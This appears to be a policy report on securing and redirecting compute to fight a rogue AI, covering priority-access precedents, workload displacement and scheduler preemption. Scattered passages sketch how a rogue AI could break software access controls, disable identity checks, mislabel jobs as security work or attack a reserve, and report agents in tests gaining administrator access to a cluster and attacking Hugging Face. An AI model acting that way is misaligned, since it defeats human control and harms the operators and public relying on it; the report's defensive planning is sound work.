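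JUPITER could still do a lot of defensive work. At half of Epoch AI's cautious estimate of the rate for Blackwell chips, it could generate about 60 billion tokens a day, or three times Maven's wartime peak.

**Shared military systems** would mainly help allies exchange information. Stanley reports that the United States, NATO and the EU already use a common digital environment to coordinate aid and training for Ukraine. Chatham House suggests forming rapid-response teams from allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already test models together. These teams could help allies agree on what the rogue AI is doing. A government is more likely to release computing power if its own experts have confirmed the threat.

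| Tool | Rough time to a first AI job | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's own regions | Hours to 3 days | Paying customers use most machines |
| Public supercomputers | 1 day to 2 weeks | Small, and foreign users need approval |
| Security-of-supply arrangements | Several weeks | Not binding, and built for defense goods |
| New compute-sharing agreement | Months | Governments have to negotiate it |

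These times are estimates, since no government has tried to use any of these tools against a rogue AI.

### China's response and its effect on the total

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI incidents as possible national emergencies, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, applied the same phases to generative AI. Its guidelines define four levels of severity and tell AI companies to monitor their systems, act quickly on incidents and review their response afterwards.

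The guidance is less developed for a rogue AI. TC260's broader safety framework lists loss of control as a risk, but Zhang and colleagues found that most existing measures target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They also say much of the technical work on emergency response has yet to be done.

Chinese officials would probably have less legal trouble getting machines than US officials would. China's Emergency Response Law lets governments requisition property from companies and individuals during an emergency, with compensation. US law gives officials no equally clear power over data centers. Chinese authorities would still need engineers who could run the clusters and a model suited to the work.

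If China cooperated, it would most likely defend its own networks with its own models and share warnings. This would add to the world's applied compute without either country letting the other into its data centers. If China refused, defenders elsewhere would lose access to its share, about 10% of the nominal stock. The 18% in other countries matters nearly twice as much to them, and the 72% in the United States matters far more than both combined.

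A refusal would be much more serious if the rogue AI were running in China. US agencies couldn't switch off Chinese machines without China's consent, and Beijing could mistake a hunter/killer AI sent to delete the copies for an American cyberattack. One percent of China's running compute is 30,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, more than JUPITER has.

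## Arranging priority access before a crisis

New agreements among competitors or between governments are among the slowest ways to get compute because people would have to negotiate them after the alarm. The US government avoids this delay for telephone lines and airliners by settling the terms in peacetime. Since 2021, officials and outside analysts have proposed doing the same for computing.

### Priority on the telephone networks

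In a disaster, so many people pick up the phone that most calls can fail. US networks are built to complete 99% of calls in the busiest hour of the year, but that can fall to 10% in a national emergency, according to eWeek's *Can You Hear Me When It Counts?*

The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) helps selected callers get through when landlines are congested. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, runs it and gives each subscriber a PIN. According to CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the subscriber dials an access number and enters the PIN, and the network then puts the call ahead of ordinary ones. The call can wait in a queue for up to 30 seconds if every line is busy, and another long-distance carrier can take it if one is down.

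People with essential jobs in government, companies and charities, from chief executives to field technicians, can join CISA's priority calling program. Information technology is one of the eligible sectors, so a cloud company's engineers could already have priority when they phone officials about a rogue AI. Subscribers pay nothing, and the carriers bill CISA 7 to 10 cents a minute for most calls.

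Wireless Priority Service (WPS) does the same for mobile phones. A subscriber dials a short code before the number, and the call takes the next free radio channel. The rules set five levels of priority, with the country's top leaders in the first and disaster recovery staff in the fifth, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Review of Rules and Requirements for Priority Services* (2022). Carriers can choose whether to offer the service. Users pay for their phones and subscriptions, but CISA doesn't charge them for the priority feature.

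GETS and WPS calls normally go ahead of other calls waiting for a connection, but don't interrupt calls in progress. However, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed in 2022 that mobile carriers may also interrupt an ordinary user's connection (preemption), or reduce its quality, to make room for a WPS user. They may never do either to a 911 call. Verizon offers preemption to some government customers (Verizon, 2025).

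Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) covers the lines themselves. If a storm cuts the cables to a hospital and a shopping mall, and the hospital has enrolled its line, the carrier must repair that line first. The carrier must also install new priority lines ahead of other orders. It may cut off other users' working lines without their consent if that is necessary to install or restore a priority line. The hospital may pay a setup fee and monthly charges. By 2022, more than 2,000 organizations had enrolled about 365,000 circuits.

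TSP would matter for a data center that loses its network links, but the rules only require carriers to give priority to traditional voice circuits, while priority for internet-based data services is voluntary. Carriers must act "promptly", which the FCC defines as "without delay", but the rules set no deadline in hours.

FirstNet is a nationwide mobile network for police, firefighters, paramedics and the organizations that support them, such as utilities. Congress created the authority that oversees it in 2012. AT&T builds and runs the network under a 25-year contract, in return for radio spectrum and up to $6.5 billion in federal payments, and emergency agencies pay for their subscriptions. First responders have priority all the time, without dialing a code. If a cell tower is full, the network can push ordinary customers off it. FirstNet operates under its own law, so the WPS rules don't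 govern how it ranks its users, but those users can add WPS to their phones.

### How well priority calls get through

Completion rates were high in the emergencies for which figures exist. The rates for September 11 and Hurricane Katrina come from Route Fifty's *Blackout is first test for emergency wireless telecom* (2003) and HMP Global Learning Network's *It's Hurricane Season Again*. CISA published the figures for Boston (CISA 2015) and Hurricane Matthew.

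| Emergency | Service | Calls | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | GETS | Over 18,000 made | 95% |
| Hurricane Katrina, first 12 days, 2005 | GETS | Over 32,000 completed | 95% |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | WPS | | 92% |
| Hurricane Matthew, 2016 | WPS | Over 3,200 made | 99% |

CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS)* gives an overall success rate of 98%. The designers aimed for 90% when call volume reaches eight times the network's capacity. At that load, at most one call in eight would get through if all callers had an equal chance.

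These figures come from the agencies that run the services, and they probably leave out people who couldn't get a dial tone. In 2009 the GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that the programs' managers measure performance better.

The evidence for TSP is weaker. Users made 3,270 requests during Katrina, according to the Office of Justice Programs, but that count doesn't show how much sooner carriers repaired the priority lines. The Department of Homeland Security later asked for repair times to make that comparison. Carriers objected to the extra work during disasters, and the FCC declined to require the data.

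On Christmas Day 2020, a bomb outside an AT&T building in Nashville knocked out phone service across the region, including FirstNet. Priority access helps users get through a congested network, but not one whose equipment is down.

TSP once required a senior official, such as the head of an agency, to request priority. Requests stalled because these officials were often unavailable and didn't know why a particular line mattered. The FCC now accepts requests from anyone who understands the need, can approve the spending and manages the organization's telecommunications. During the response to the Boston bombing, CISA's predecessor rushed through 152 new WPS enrollments. A compute scheme would need similar flexibility, because the engineer who understands a new threat may not be on any pre-approved list.

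### Airliners on call

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is the usual model for a compute reserve. Since the early 1950s, US airlines have pledged passenger and cargo planes that the Pentagon can call on when it runs short of its own.

The program attracts airlines mainly with peacetime business. The Pentagon moves a lot of troops and cargo by charter flight and gives this work to airlines in the program, with larger shares for those that pledge more. Members can also compete for contracts to fly federal employees on ordinary routes. In return, each airline keeps its pledged planes in good order and has at least four crews available for each plane. The planes carry ordinary passengers until the Pentagon needs them, and the airline's own crews keep flying them after that.

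The program has three stages:

- Stage I, for a regional crisis
- Stage II, for a major war in one region
- Stage III, for national mobilization

Once the Pentagon assigns a mission, the airline must have a plane ready within 24 to 48 hours, depending on the stage. The Pentagon pays standard rates that it sets in advance based on the airlines' costs. The government can insure planes against war damage when commercial insurers won't.

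The Pentagon has activated the fleet for only three operations and has never used Stage III. It called Stage I in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Stage II in January 1991. It called Stage I again in 2003 for the invasion of Iraq and in August 2021 for the evacuation from Afghanistan. The 2021 activation used 18 planes, which carried evacuees onward from bases outside Afghanistan.

Deciding to activate the fleet took longer than the airlines' response time. Kabul fell on August 15, 2021, and the Pentagon activated the fleet on August 22. In 1990, the Pentagon waited about two weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, although some airlines had already volunteered planes. A 24-hour response time is therefore useful on the first day only if someone is willing to order the activation immediately.

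The Space Force has applied the same idea to satellites. In *US Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve*, Davenport argues that lessons from the air fleet can help attract companies to that program.

### The National Strategic Computing Reserve

The oldest official plan for a compute reserve is *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), published by the National Science and Technology Council, a White House committee. It grew out of a consortium that lent supercomputers to COVID-19 researchers in 2020. The consortium's leaders had argued for a permanent version in the Scientific American article *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve*, comparing it to the country's emergency oil stocks.

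The blueprint describes a coalition of government laboratories, universities, nonprofits and companies that would contribute machines, data and experts. A program office would write the rules for starting and ending an activation, and a separate federal body would approve them. The office would hold at least one exercise a year, partly so that the people who run the machines would get to know the scientists who need to use them.

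The blueprint does not set prices. It suggests that when a federally funded laboratory buys a new system, the government pay for some extra capacity. The laboratory could use the extra machines for its own research in normal times but would have to hand over a much larger part of the system in an emergency. Commercial cloud companies might be reimbursed instead. The estimated cost is $2 million a year for the office, $2 million a year for software to connect the members' systems, and an extra 20% on an agency's computing spending.

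Applying the 20% rule at commercial scale would mean reserving 4.4 to 6 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the AI compute probably running in the United States. The chips alone would cost roughly $60 to 100 billion at Epoch AI's estimated prices for GB200 chips, counting each as 2.5 H100s. But defenders might not need that much. A stock of 24,000 H100-equivalents, the size of JUPITER, would cost $300 to 400 million on the same assumptions and could still handle several times Maven's wartime peak.

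The blueprint is also better suited to science than to fighting an intelligent opponent. Users would submit proposals and wait for a review, and they would have to plan to release their data and code to the public. Publishing these makes sense for a hurricane model, but defenders wouldn't want a rogue AI to read their code. The council wrote that the consortium's focus on open research was inadequate for cybersecurity and defense, and that the reserve would have to handle sensitive work, but it didn't propose a system of security clearances.

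Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sells supercomputers, argued that members of the reserve shouldn't be able to opt out when their machines match a need. It also warned that the crisis itself might disrupt the reserve's machines. Both points would matter more in a rogue AI emergency than in most disasters. A rogue AI could attack the reserve deliberately, whereas a hurricane usually damages data centers in one region.

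Progress since 2021 has been slow. *National Strategic Computing Reserve (NSCR)* (Parashar, 2022) listed exercises, incentives and activation rules among the next steps. The first exercise took place in August 2024, according to IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025). Twenty experts, mostly from government, discussed a gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and a volcanic eruption in Washington State.

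*National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity". Participants hadn't settled how large a crisis should trigger it, or whether it should help run the response or only support research. They thought agencies could solve the technical problems of connecting their systems fairly quickly. Getting legal permission to share machines was a much bigger obstacle. That can take months, even in a crisis, and may need a new law or a presidential order. The companies that own most of the compute weren't in the discussion, because the organizers had left private industry for a later exercise.

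A pilot office exists, and its members include the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, according to NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. NITRD lists two activities for the office, the report on the 2024 exercise and a workshop in March 2025. Standby machines and pre-approved access are still goals.

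### The 2026 proposals

The newer proposals come from people worried about war, and they start with commercial data centers. Andreas Theodoropoulos (2026) of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, proposes a Strategic Compute Reserve modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. In peacetime, the Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centers, secure them and certify them, so that they could switch to classified work in a war. He argues that a war with China would need far more compute than the Pentagon currently plans for.

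Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major, also wants contracts like those for the air fleet but would handle security differently (*The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis*, 2026). Classified work currently has to run in dedicated, government-controlled facilities. Carroll suggests that in emergencies defined in advance, the military should run it in ordinary commercial data centers and rely on software to control who can see the data and to erase it afterwards. Google Cloud already protects sensitive but unclassified government data this way. She admits that software controls aren't foolproof but thinks quick access could let the military retrain an important model in days instead of weeks.

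Her approach would make far more machines available than certifying sites one by one, but it looks riskier against a rogue AI than against a foreign army, because a rogue AI might be very good at breaking software controls. OpenAI's agents, which were not trying to fight a war, gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters in July.

Peacetime certification is slower but has begun on a small scale. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos plan to sell a version of CoreWeave's AI cloud that meets the rules for classified work, with Leidos handling the accreditation. This would add classified capacity, but it wouldn't give the government a claim on the machines CoreWeave rents to ordinary customers.

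Clearance would matter less for some of the work against a rogue AI than in a war with China. Defenders could scan open-source code in any data center whose operator they trusted, if the model's developer agreed to put the weights there. They would need much stricter arrangements for hospital logs or for intelligence about where the rogue AI is running.

Carroll also opposes stockpiling chips in classified data centers, because the chips would sit idle between crises and the government would compete with commercial buyers for scarce hardware. The blueprint's approach would reduce the idle time, since laboratories would use the extra machines every day. The government would still compete for hardware, although a reserve the size of JUPITER would hardly affect the market.

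None of these plans appears to have money to reserve machines. NITRD's coordination office sponsored the 2024 exercise, but an exercise costs little. The Pentagon has asked for nearly $30 billion in its 2027 budget to replace scattered GPU clusters with integrated AI infrastructure, which is different from buying the right to use commercial machines in an emergency.

### Phone calls and clusters

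A priority phone call uses very little of the network. If each of the 32,000 GETS calls in the first 12 days after Katrina lasted ten minutes, about 19 would have been in progress at a time, on average. At 10 cents a minute, the calls would have cost $32,000. By comparison, renting Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 costs up to $1.25 billion a month.

Waiting for capacity also works much better for phone calls than for computing jobs. If an exchange has 1,000 busy lines and calls last three minutes on average, more than five lines become free every second, so a caller at the front of the queue gets one almost immediately. In a cluster of 1,000 servers, each running a ten-day job, with finishing times spread evenly, one server would become free about every 14 minutes. Defenders who needed half the cluster would wait five days. To get that much on the first day, they would have to interrupt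 other people's work, which GETS doesn't do.

Requests to a model that a provider already runs are much more like phone calls, because most finish within seconds or minutes. The provider can therefore put defenders' requests at the front of the queue without stopping anyone else's job. The load could also be small. Maven's wartime peak was about one part in 20,000 of what the world was processing at the end of 2025. A developer could probably give approved defenders this priority with little effect on other customers.

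It would still need protections that a phone service doesn't:

- **A limit on volume.** A person with a GETS card makes one call at a time, but a single software account can send millions of requests. The GETS rolls grew from nearly 79,000 cards in 2003 to over 330,000 by 2022 without swamping the network. A few careless users with automated agents could fill a priority queue for AI requests.
- **Stronger identity checks.** If the system that checks PINs fails, GETS lets calls through automatically. For AI requests this would be dangerous, because a rogue AI could disable the check and then use the defenders' own priority lane. The provider would have to block requests it couldn't verify, even if that delayed some real defenders.
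- **Legal protection for the provider.** CISA told the FCC that carriers would be unlikely to offer priority service without the liability protection in its rules. AI companies would probably want something similar.

The air fleet is a better model when defenders need whole machines for weeks, because it takes equipment away from paying customers and compensates the owner. Its main incentive might also work for compute, since nearly $30 billion of Pentagon business would interest most cloud companies, and the Pentagon could give larger shares to those that pledged more machines. But cloud companies need that business less than charter airlines do. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In a market this tight, a provider might prefer customers who don't ask for the right to take its machines, so the government would probably have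 to pay extra for that right.

An airliner also needs much less preparation. It can carry soldiers as easily as tourists, while a cluster may have unsuitable chips, no copy of the defenders' model and staff without clearances. A useful contract would have to deal with these problems in advance:

| Term | Civil Reserve Air Fleet | What a compute contract could specify |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Standard rates set in advance | A rate per chip-hour, a standby fee, and who compensates displaced customers |
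| Security | Airlines pass military safety inspections | Cleared staff, approved sites, and permission to load particular models |
| Notice | 24 to 48 hours | Minutes for model requests, 1 to 2 days for whole clusters |
| Practice | Airlines fly military charters all year | Defenders regularly run real work on the provider's machines |

The notice periods for compute are guesses, but a provider that had rehearsed could probably meet them for part of its fleet. Rehearsals would have to interrupt some customers' jobs at short notice to test whether the jobs restart properly afterwards. A tabletop exercise can't test that, though it can reveal missing legal authority, as the 2024 exercise did.

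## Choosing which commercial workloads to displace

A contract or a rated order can give defenders a claim on machines, but somebody still has to decide whose work stops. Idle capacity might cover the first defensive jobs. Once it runs out, defenders have to take machines that customers are using.

### An order of release

The order below starts with work that can resume later and whose delay hurts few people outside the company doing it. It ends with work that people's safety depends on.

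| Workload, first to last | What stops | When harm appears | Can users recover the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research runs | New models and experiments | Weeks to months | Mostly, if the job has a recent checkpoint (a saved copy of its state) |
| Batch jobs, which nobody is waiting for live | Document processing, simulations, data preparation | Hours to days | Yes, unless a deadline passes |
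| Consumer entertainment | Video and image generation, social media feeds, choice of advertisements | Minutes, but mild | Lost sales are gone, but little else is |
| General business use | Coding assistants, customer service, office agents | Minutes to hours | Partly, because half-finished tasks need repair |
| Critical services | AI tools in hospitals, banks, utilities, emergency services and government | Seconds to hours | Sometimes not at all |

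**Training and research** are the first workloads to displace, partly because a few companies control so much of this work. Research and development at the five leading developers probably used 19% to 25% of the AI computing power running at the end of 2025. Pausing a developer's internal runs might also take machines away from the rogue AI, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of the company's own tests. But some research is about safety, and some training runs will produce the model that defenders want next month, so developers should be able to exempt a few projects.

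Batch jobs can usually wait, though a bank's overnight fraud checks can't wait long. Customers who buy discounted "spot" capacity from a cloud company have already agreed that the company can take it back, and customers with urgent work have good reason not to buy it.

**Consumer entertainment** has one real precedent for displacement. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its video app, Sora, which was using a lot of compute during an industry-wide shortage (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). The company had reportedly already moved Sora's processing capacity to a new model for coding and business products (*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*). This was an easy case, because Sora was losing about $1 million a day and had lost more than half of its daily users. Most of the compute in this class probably goes to choosing posts and advertisements. Companies could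 keep those services running on simpler models and accept lower revenue.

Consumer chatbots are harder to classify because the same $20 subscription can pay for a student's requests for jokes and a nurse's questions about a drug. Lowering usage limits or switching users to a smaller model would free machines without cutting anyone off completely.

**General business use** comes late in the order of displacement because agents now carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had passed 10 million weekly users by July, and that an agent stopping midway can disrupt every workflow it was managing. For example, an agent might be stopped after booking a shipment but before paying for it. Operators could let agents finish their current tasks before releasing the machines,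 but this would cause some delay for the defenders.

### Evidence from outages

A capacity shortage at ChatGPT on July 30, 2026, accidentally tested cutting consumer service before business service. For about 87 minutes, some conversations failed for users of the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, but OpenAI reported no effect on its public API, which other companies build their products on. So a provider can lose consumer capacity without losing its business service, at least briefly. Service was back about 20 minutes after engineers began adding and moving capacity.

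A week earlier, a supplier's faulty network maintenance disrupted ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex for nearly seven hours, according to OpenAI. Shorter failures are common, so businesses are used to losing AI for an hour, but they have hardly any experience of losing it for a week. The Next Web counted roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in about nine months. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?* recorded 17 incidents for Claude in the year to August 2026, averaging 49 minutes. Outage.Report relies on user reports, so the two counts aren't comparable.

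The failure at Amazon Web Services on October 19–20, 2025 lasted longer and affected many more kinds of customer. A software fault emptied the main address record for one database service in Northern Virginia, and services that relied on the database began to fail. The tracking site Downdetector received over 11 million user reports about more than 2,500 companies, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Amazon cloud outage takes down many online services around the world*. Users reported problems with Snapchat and the games Roblox and Fortnite, among others. Nation.Cymru listed reports of trouble at Britain's tax authority and at the banks Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. The number of complaints doesn't measure how much harm anyone suffered.

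Engineers restored the address records in under three hours, but the disruption lasted 14.5 hours, and some data-analysis clusters stayed unavailable for about 28 hours (AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*). Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but the system that manages them had so many to reconnect at once that it stopped making progress, and engineers had to limit incoming requests. Displaced customers could have the same trouble if defenders handed back a million machines at once, so returning them in stages would be safer.

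Amazon's engineers also followed the order proposed here on a small scale. While they were short of servers, they slowed background tasks to protect requests that needed an immediate answer.

### Finding the critical customers

American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the public sector, where the AI's output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. Over half of federal agencies are adopting agents, and agents handle complex tasks in nearly every critical infrastructure sector, including healthcare, banking and emergency management. These counts don't distinguish uses that could be paused for a day or more, such as many benefits decisions, from uses that couldn't stop even for a minute, such as ambulance dispatch.

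The company that runs the machines may not know which of its jobs are like the dispatcher's. Suppose a hospital buys software that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The software company sends each case to a model through an API, and the model's developer rents its chips from a cloud provider. The cloud provider knows only that it has one large customer, the developer. The developer knows about the software company but not the hospital, and the hospital may not know that its software depends on that model.

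Amazon's outage exposed hidden dependencies of this kind inside a single company. Customers in every region of the world temporarily couldn't use their usual credentials to run queries on one data-analysis service, because it looked up user groups through Northern Virginia. Amazon's support center switched to another region as planned, but a faulty account system then blocked customers from opening support cases for nearly three hours. Engineers will miss more of these dependencies in their customers' systems than in the ones they built themselves.

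Confidentiality makes it harder to identify critical customers. Contracts and encryption can prevent an operator from seeing what a customer is doing, and intelligence agencies may not want their suppliers to know what they are running. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* warns that Pentagon networks use the same commercial power and servers as industry, so cutting off civilian customers could also disrupt military ones. A full list of critical customers would also be very useful to a rogue AI looking for targets.

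### Cutting off the defenders' own tools

Some work that looks like ordinary business use already defends against attacks. The American Security Project lists detecting network intrusions among the jobs that AI agents do for government. It also reports that 60% of US infrastructure operators have adopted AI, but it cites a 2025 article about AI security tools, so the figure probably refers to those tools rather than AI in general.

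Ordinary outages have already affected security work. On October 27, 2026, most of OpenAI's hosted code reviews and security reviews for private GitHub projects had elevated error rates, according to an incident list in Pingoru's *Degraded Performace on ChatGPT Work* (2026). An August outage at Anthropic affected its general models and Mythos 5, which belongs to a line of models that Anthropic gives to security organizations. The outage had lasted over two hours when Sharma's *You're not alone* (2026) reported it.

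Cutting commercial workloads indiscriminately could easily weaken the defense. Companies that repair their own code with AI work much faster than the open-source maintainers who receive Anthropic's reports. If defenders took machines from the companies' coding assistants to scan more open-source projects, the companies would make fewer repairs while the new reports waited in the maintainers' queue.

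Operators could exempt security work in every class, but a rogue AI could label its own jobs as security work, so operators would have to check both the label and who requested the exemption. Automatic defenses can also block legitimate traffic. During the July 23 outage, the supplier's protections against traffic floods did this just after service had begun to recover, causing a second wave of failures.

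### The price of a week

Taking a million H100-equivalents, about 2% to 3% of what is running, for a week would give defenders 168 million chip-hours. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI costs $1.25 billion a month and covers the 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 plus a share of Colossus 2. Attributing the whole payment to Colossus 1 gives a ceiling on the rental price of about $5.70 per chip-hour. The defenders' week would cost about $500 million at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, and about $960 million at the ceiling.

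For comparison, Anthropic alone plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to Forlini (2026).

Displaced customers could lose more than the rental price of the compute. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is $1.82 of revenue per dollar of compute. If half of the spending went to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about $3.64. Taking the million H100-equivalents from paying users would then cost the developer about $1.8 billion in revenue at the $3 price. Taking them from research would cost almost no revenue that week, which is another reason to displace research first.

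A chip's rental price leaves out most of the harm that displacing its workload would do to people other than the renter. A chip-hour costs the same whether it produces cartoons or helps a doctor read a scan, and the patient isn't a party to the rental contract. The price is also set by customers renting a few machines at a time, and it would rise for everybody if a million H100-equivalents left the market in a day. An auction would be a poor way to decide who keeps their machines, because an advertising company can easily outbid a county hospital.

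### How electricity companies choose

When a grid runs short of power, its operator orders utilities to disconnect some customers so that the whole system doesn't collapse. This is called load-shedding. Utilities usually rotate the cuts among neighborhoods and skip circuits that serve hospitals and other priority customers, which they list in advance.

A list of workloads to protect can leave out something the emergency response depends on. In February 2021 a winter storm left Texas badly short of electricity, and the grid operator ordered cuts of up to 20,000 MW. Many natural gas facilities had never registered as critical, so utilities cut their power too, which reduced the fuel reaching gas-fired power stations. Frozen equipment reduced the gas supply more, but the power cuts made the electricity shortage worse. Texas has since required its regulators to identify critical gas facilities.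 In a rogue AI emergency, security monitoring could be left off the list in the same way, and displacing it could weaken the defense.

Data center operators can make cuts more selectively than utilities, because they can stop one job and leave others running. A utility switches off whole circuits, so protecting a hospital usually means protecting the houses around it too. In Texas, this left few circuits to rotate the outages among.

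But nobody keeps the list. AI data centers aren't among the 16 sectors the US government designates as critical infrastructure. The American Security Project wants to make them the seventeenth, which would put one agency in charge of coordinating their protection. Backup is also uneven. Federal rules require redundancy for high-impact government systems in commercial clouds, but they don't cover privately owned utilities. Hospitals have emergency generators, but probably far fewer have a second AI supplier ready.

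A priority tag could replace part of the list. A hospital's software company would tag urgent requests, and the developer and cloud provider would pass the tag along without learning the hospital's name. Someone would have to audit a sample of the tagged requests and limit how many each company could tag, because otherwise most companies would tag everything.

### How much could be released

In the table below, each class's share of working compute is a guess based on how much compute the leading developers use for research and how much Meta and Google appear to use for feeds and advertisements. The other columns show how much of each class operators might release. "Low" harm means mainly delays for developers and researchers. "Moderate" harm also includes lost entertainment and some lost business, and "severe" harm means widespread disruption with some failures in critical services.

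| Workload | Share of working compute | Low cost | Moderate cost | Severe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research | 30% | 50–80% | 70–90% | 90–100% |
| Batch jobs | 12% | 30–60% | 50–80% | 80–95% |
| Consumer entertainment | 20% | 0% | 30–70% | 70–95% |
| General business use | 31% | 0% | 0–10% | 30–70% |
| Critical services and security work | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total released** | | **19–31%** | **33–54%** | **60–82%** |

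The zeros in the critical row show what operators would intend, but they could cut some critical work by mistake. If they misclassified a third of critical work as general business and then cut business use by half, a sixth of all critical work would lose its machines. In the moderate-cost case, where business use is cut by at most 10%, the same mistake would affect at most about one-thirtieth of critical work.

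Defenders may never need to cut off businesses. Worldwide, 6 to 13 million H100-equivalents could be redirected with little disruption, before subtracting machines that defenders can't lawfully reach or that can't run their software. Scanning code and reading logs would need only a small part of that, so cutting off businesses would be hard to justify unless most of the research machines turned out to be unusable.

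## Clearing a running cluster and starting new work

Stopping a customer's job takes seconds, but starting defensive work on the freed machines takes longer because engineers also have to protect the customer's data, check for tampering and start a very large model. The table gives rough estimates for a few thousand accelerators whose owner has prepared for the change.

| Step | Likely time | Who does it |
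|---|---|---|
| Give notice | 0 to 2 minutes | Software |
| Save a checkpoint | 10 seconds to a few minutes | Software, if the job can save itself |
| Stop jobs, or let them finish ("draining") | Seconds to stop, minutes to weeks to drain | Software, with people handling exceptions |
| Erase customer data | Seconds to an hour | Software |
| Check for compromise | 10 to 30 minutes, or days after signs of a break-in | Software first, then specialists |
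| Change network and access settings | Minutes with tested scripts, otherwise hours | People |
| Install software | 5 to 30 minutes | Software, from a copy that people prepared |
| Load and start the model | 2 minutes to 2 hours | Software |
| Test the model and admit traffic | 10 minutes to several hours | People |

Each server goes through most of these steps in order, but thousands of servers can do so at the same time. A large cluster therefore needn't take much longer than a small one, except where the servers share something, such as storage or an engineer's attention. Engineers can also start before any machine is free. While lawyers are still talking to the owner, they can copy the weights to the site, write the new network rules and build a disk image, which is a ready-made copy of the operating system and all the software.

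### How schedulers stop jobs

A scheduler is a program that assigns jobs to servers. In Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, each job has a priority number, which is zero unless someone sets another. When there is no room for a new job, the scheduler looks for a server where stopping lower-priority jobs would make enough room. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption*, those jobs get 30 seconds by default to finish what they are doing before the system kills them. A service's owner can limit how many of its copies may be down at once, but the scheduler overrides that limit if it can't make room any other way.

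Slurm, which is common on research clusters, has preemption switched off by default, according to Slurm's *Preemption*. An administrator who switches it on can have Slurm cancel, requeue or suspend preempted jobs. A suspended job is easy to resume but stays in memory, so a large defensive model might not fit beside it. Switching preemption on requires restarting Slurm's control programs. In an emergency, administrators would probably cancel jobs by hand.

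Some operators already displace a lot of work every day. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average eviction rate of about 50% for low-priority tasks on a 10,365-GPU Alibaba cluster in October 2024. The rate was about 2% at quiet times and reached 94% in the late morning of the busiest week.

Alibaba's scheduler doesn't preempt language model training or live inference. Google's scheduler for TPUs tends to evict medium-sized jobs rather than the largest ones, because the largest take so long to restart, according to *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025). So schedulers often protect the big training runs that defenders would want to displace first. An engineer can override this in minutes, but someone has to authorize it.

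Waiting for jobs to finish would usually take too long. Most tasks on the Alibaba cluster were short, but the longest 1% ran for more than 19.8 days.

### Capacity that clouds can take back

AWS normally warns customers two minutes before it takes back a discounted spot machine. By default, Google gives the customer's software up to 30 seconds to shut down, although customers can ask for an extra 120 seconds' notice, according to Google Cloud's *Spot VMs*.

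Many of the machines defenders would most want aren't spot machines. Google doesn't offer spot terms on its A4X machines, which use Nvidia's GB200 chips, or on servers rented without its virtualization software. Customers with ordinary GPU machines get an hour's warning before maintenance interrupts them, so they may not have built their software to survive an interruption with only 30 seconds' warning.

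AWS also lets customers with reserved capacity lend it to others and take it back with two minutes' notice. A government agency could keep a compute reserve this way, lending the machines out in peacetime and reclaiming them in an emergency. It would have to pay for the reservation, but the machines wouldn't sit idle.

### Lost work

A job that stops without warning loses all work since its last checkpoint. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that a training run on about 16,000 GPUs with a checkpoint every 30 minutes loses an average of 4,096 GPU-hours each time, or 15 minutes of work per chip.

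Many operators save less often. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzed a Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, where a training job saved its progress about every 2.2 hours for most of its run. The job lost an average of 0.98 hours of work in each of 23 unplanned stops. Saving took about 18 to 32 seconds, so a two-minute warning would have been long enough, but Google's default 30-second warning might not have been.

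Lost work is a small cost if jobs have checkpoints. If defenders took a million H100-equivalents and every job on them lost an hour, the lost work would be worth about $3 million at the $3 hourly rental price used earlier, compared with about $500 million to rent the same chips for a week. Operators could reduce the loss by waiting for each job's next checkpoint, but at the Korean cluster's usual interval that could take more than two hours. It makes more sense to order an immediate save and then stop the job. The main problem is jobs that can't save their progress, because they have to start again from the beginning.

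### Restarting a large job

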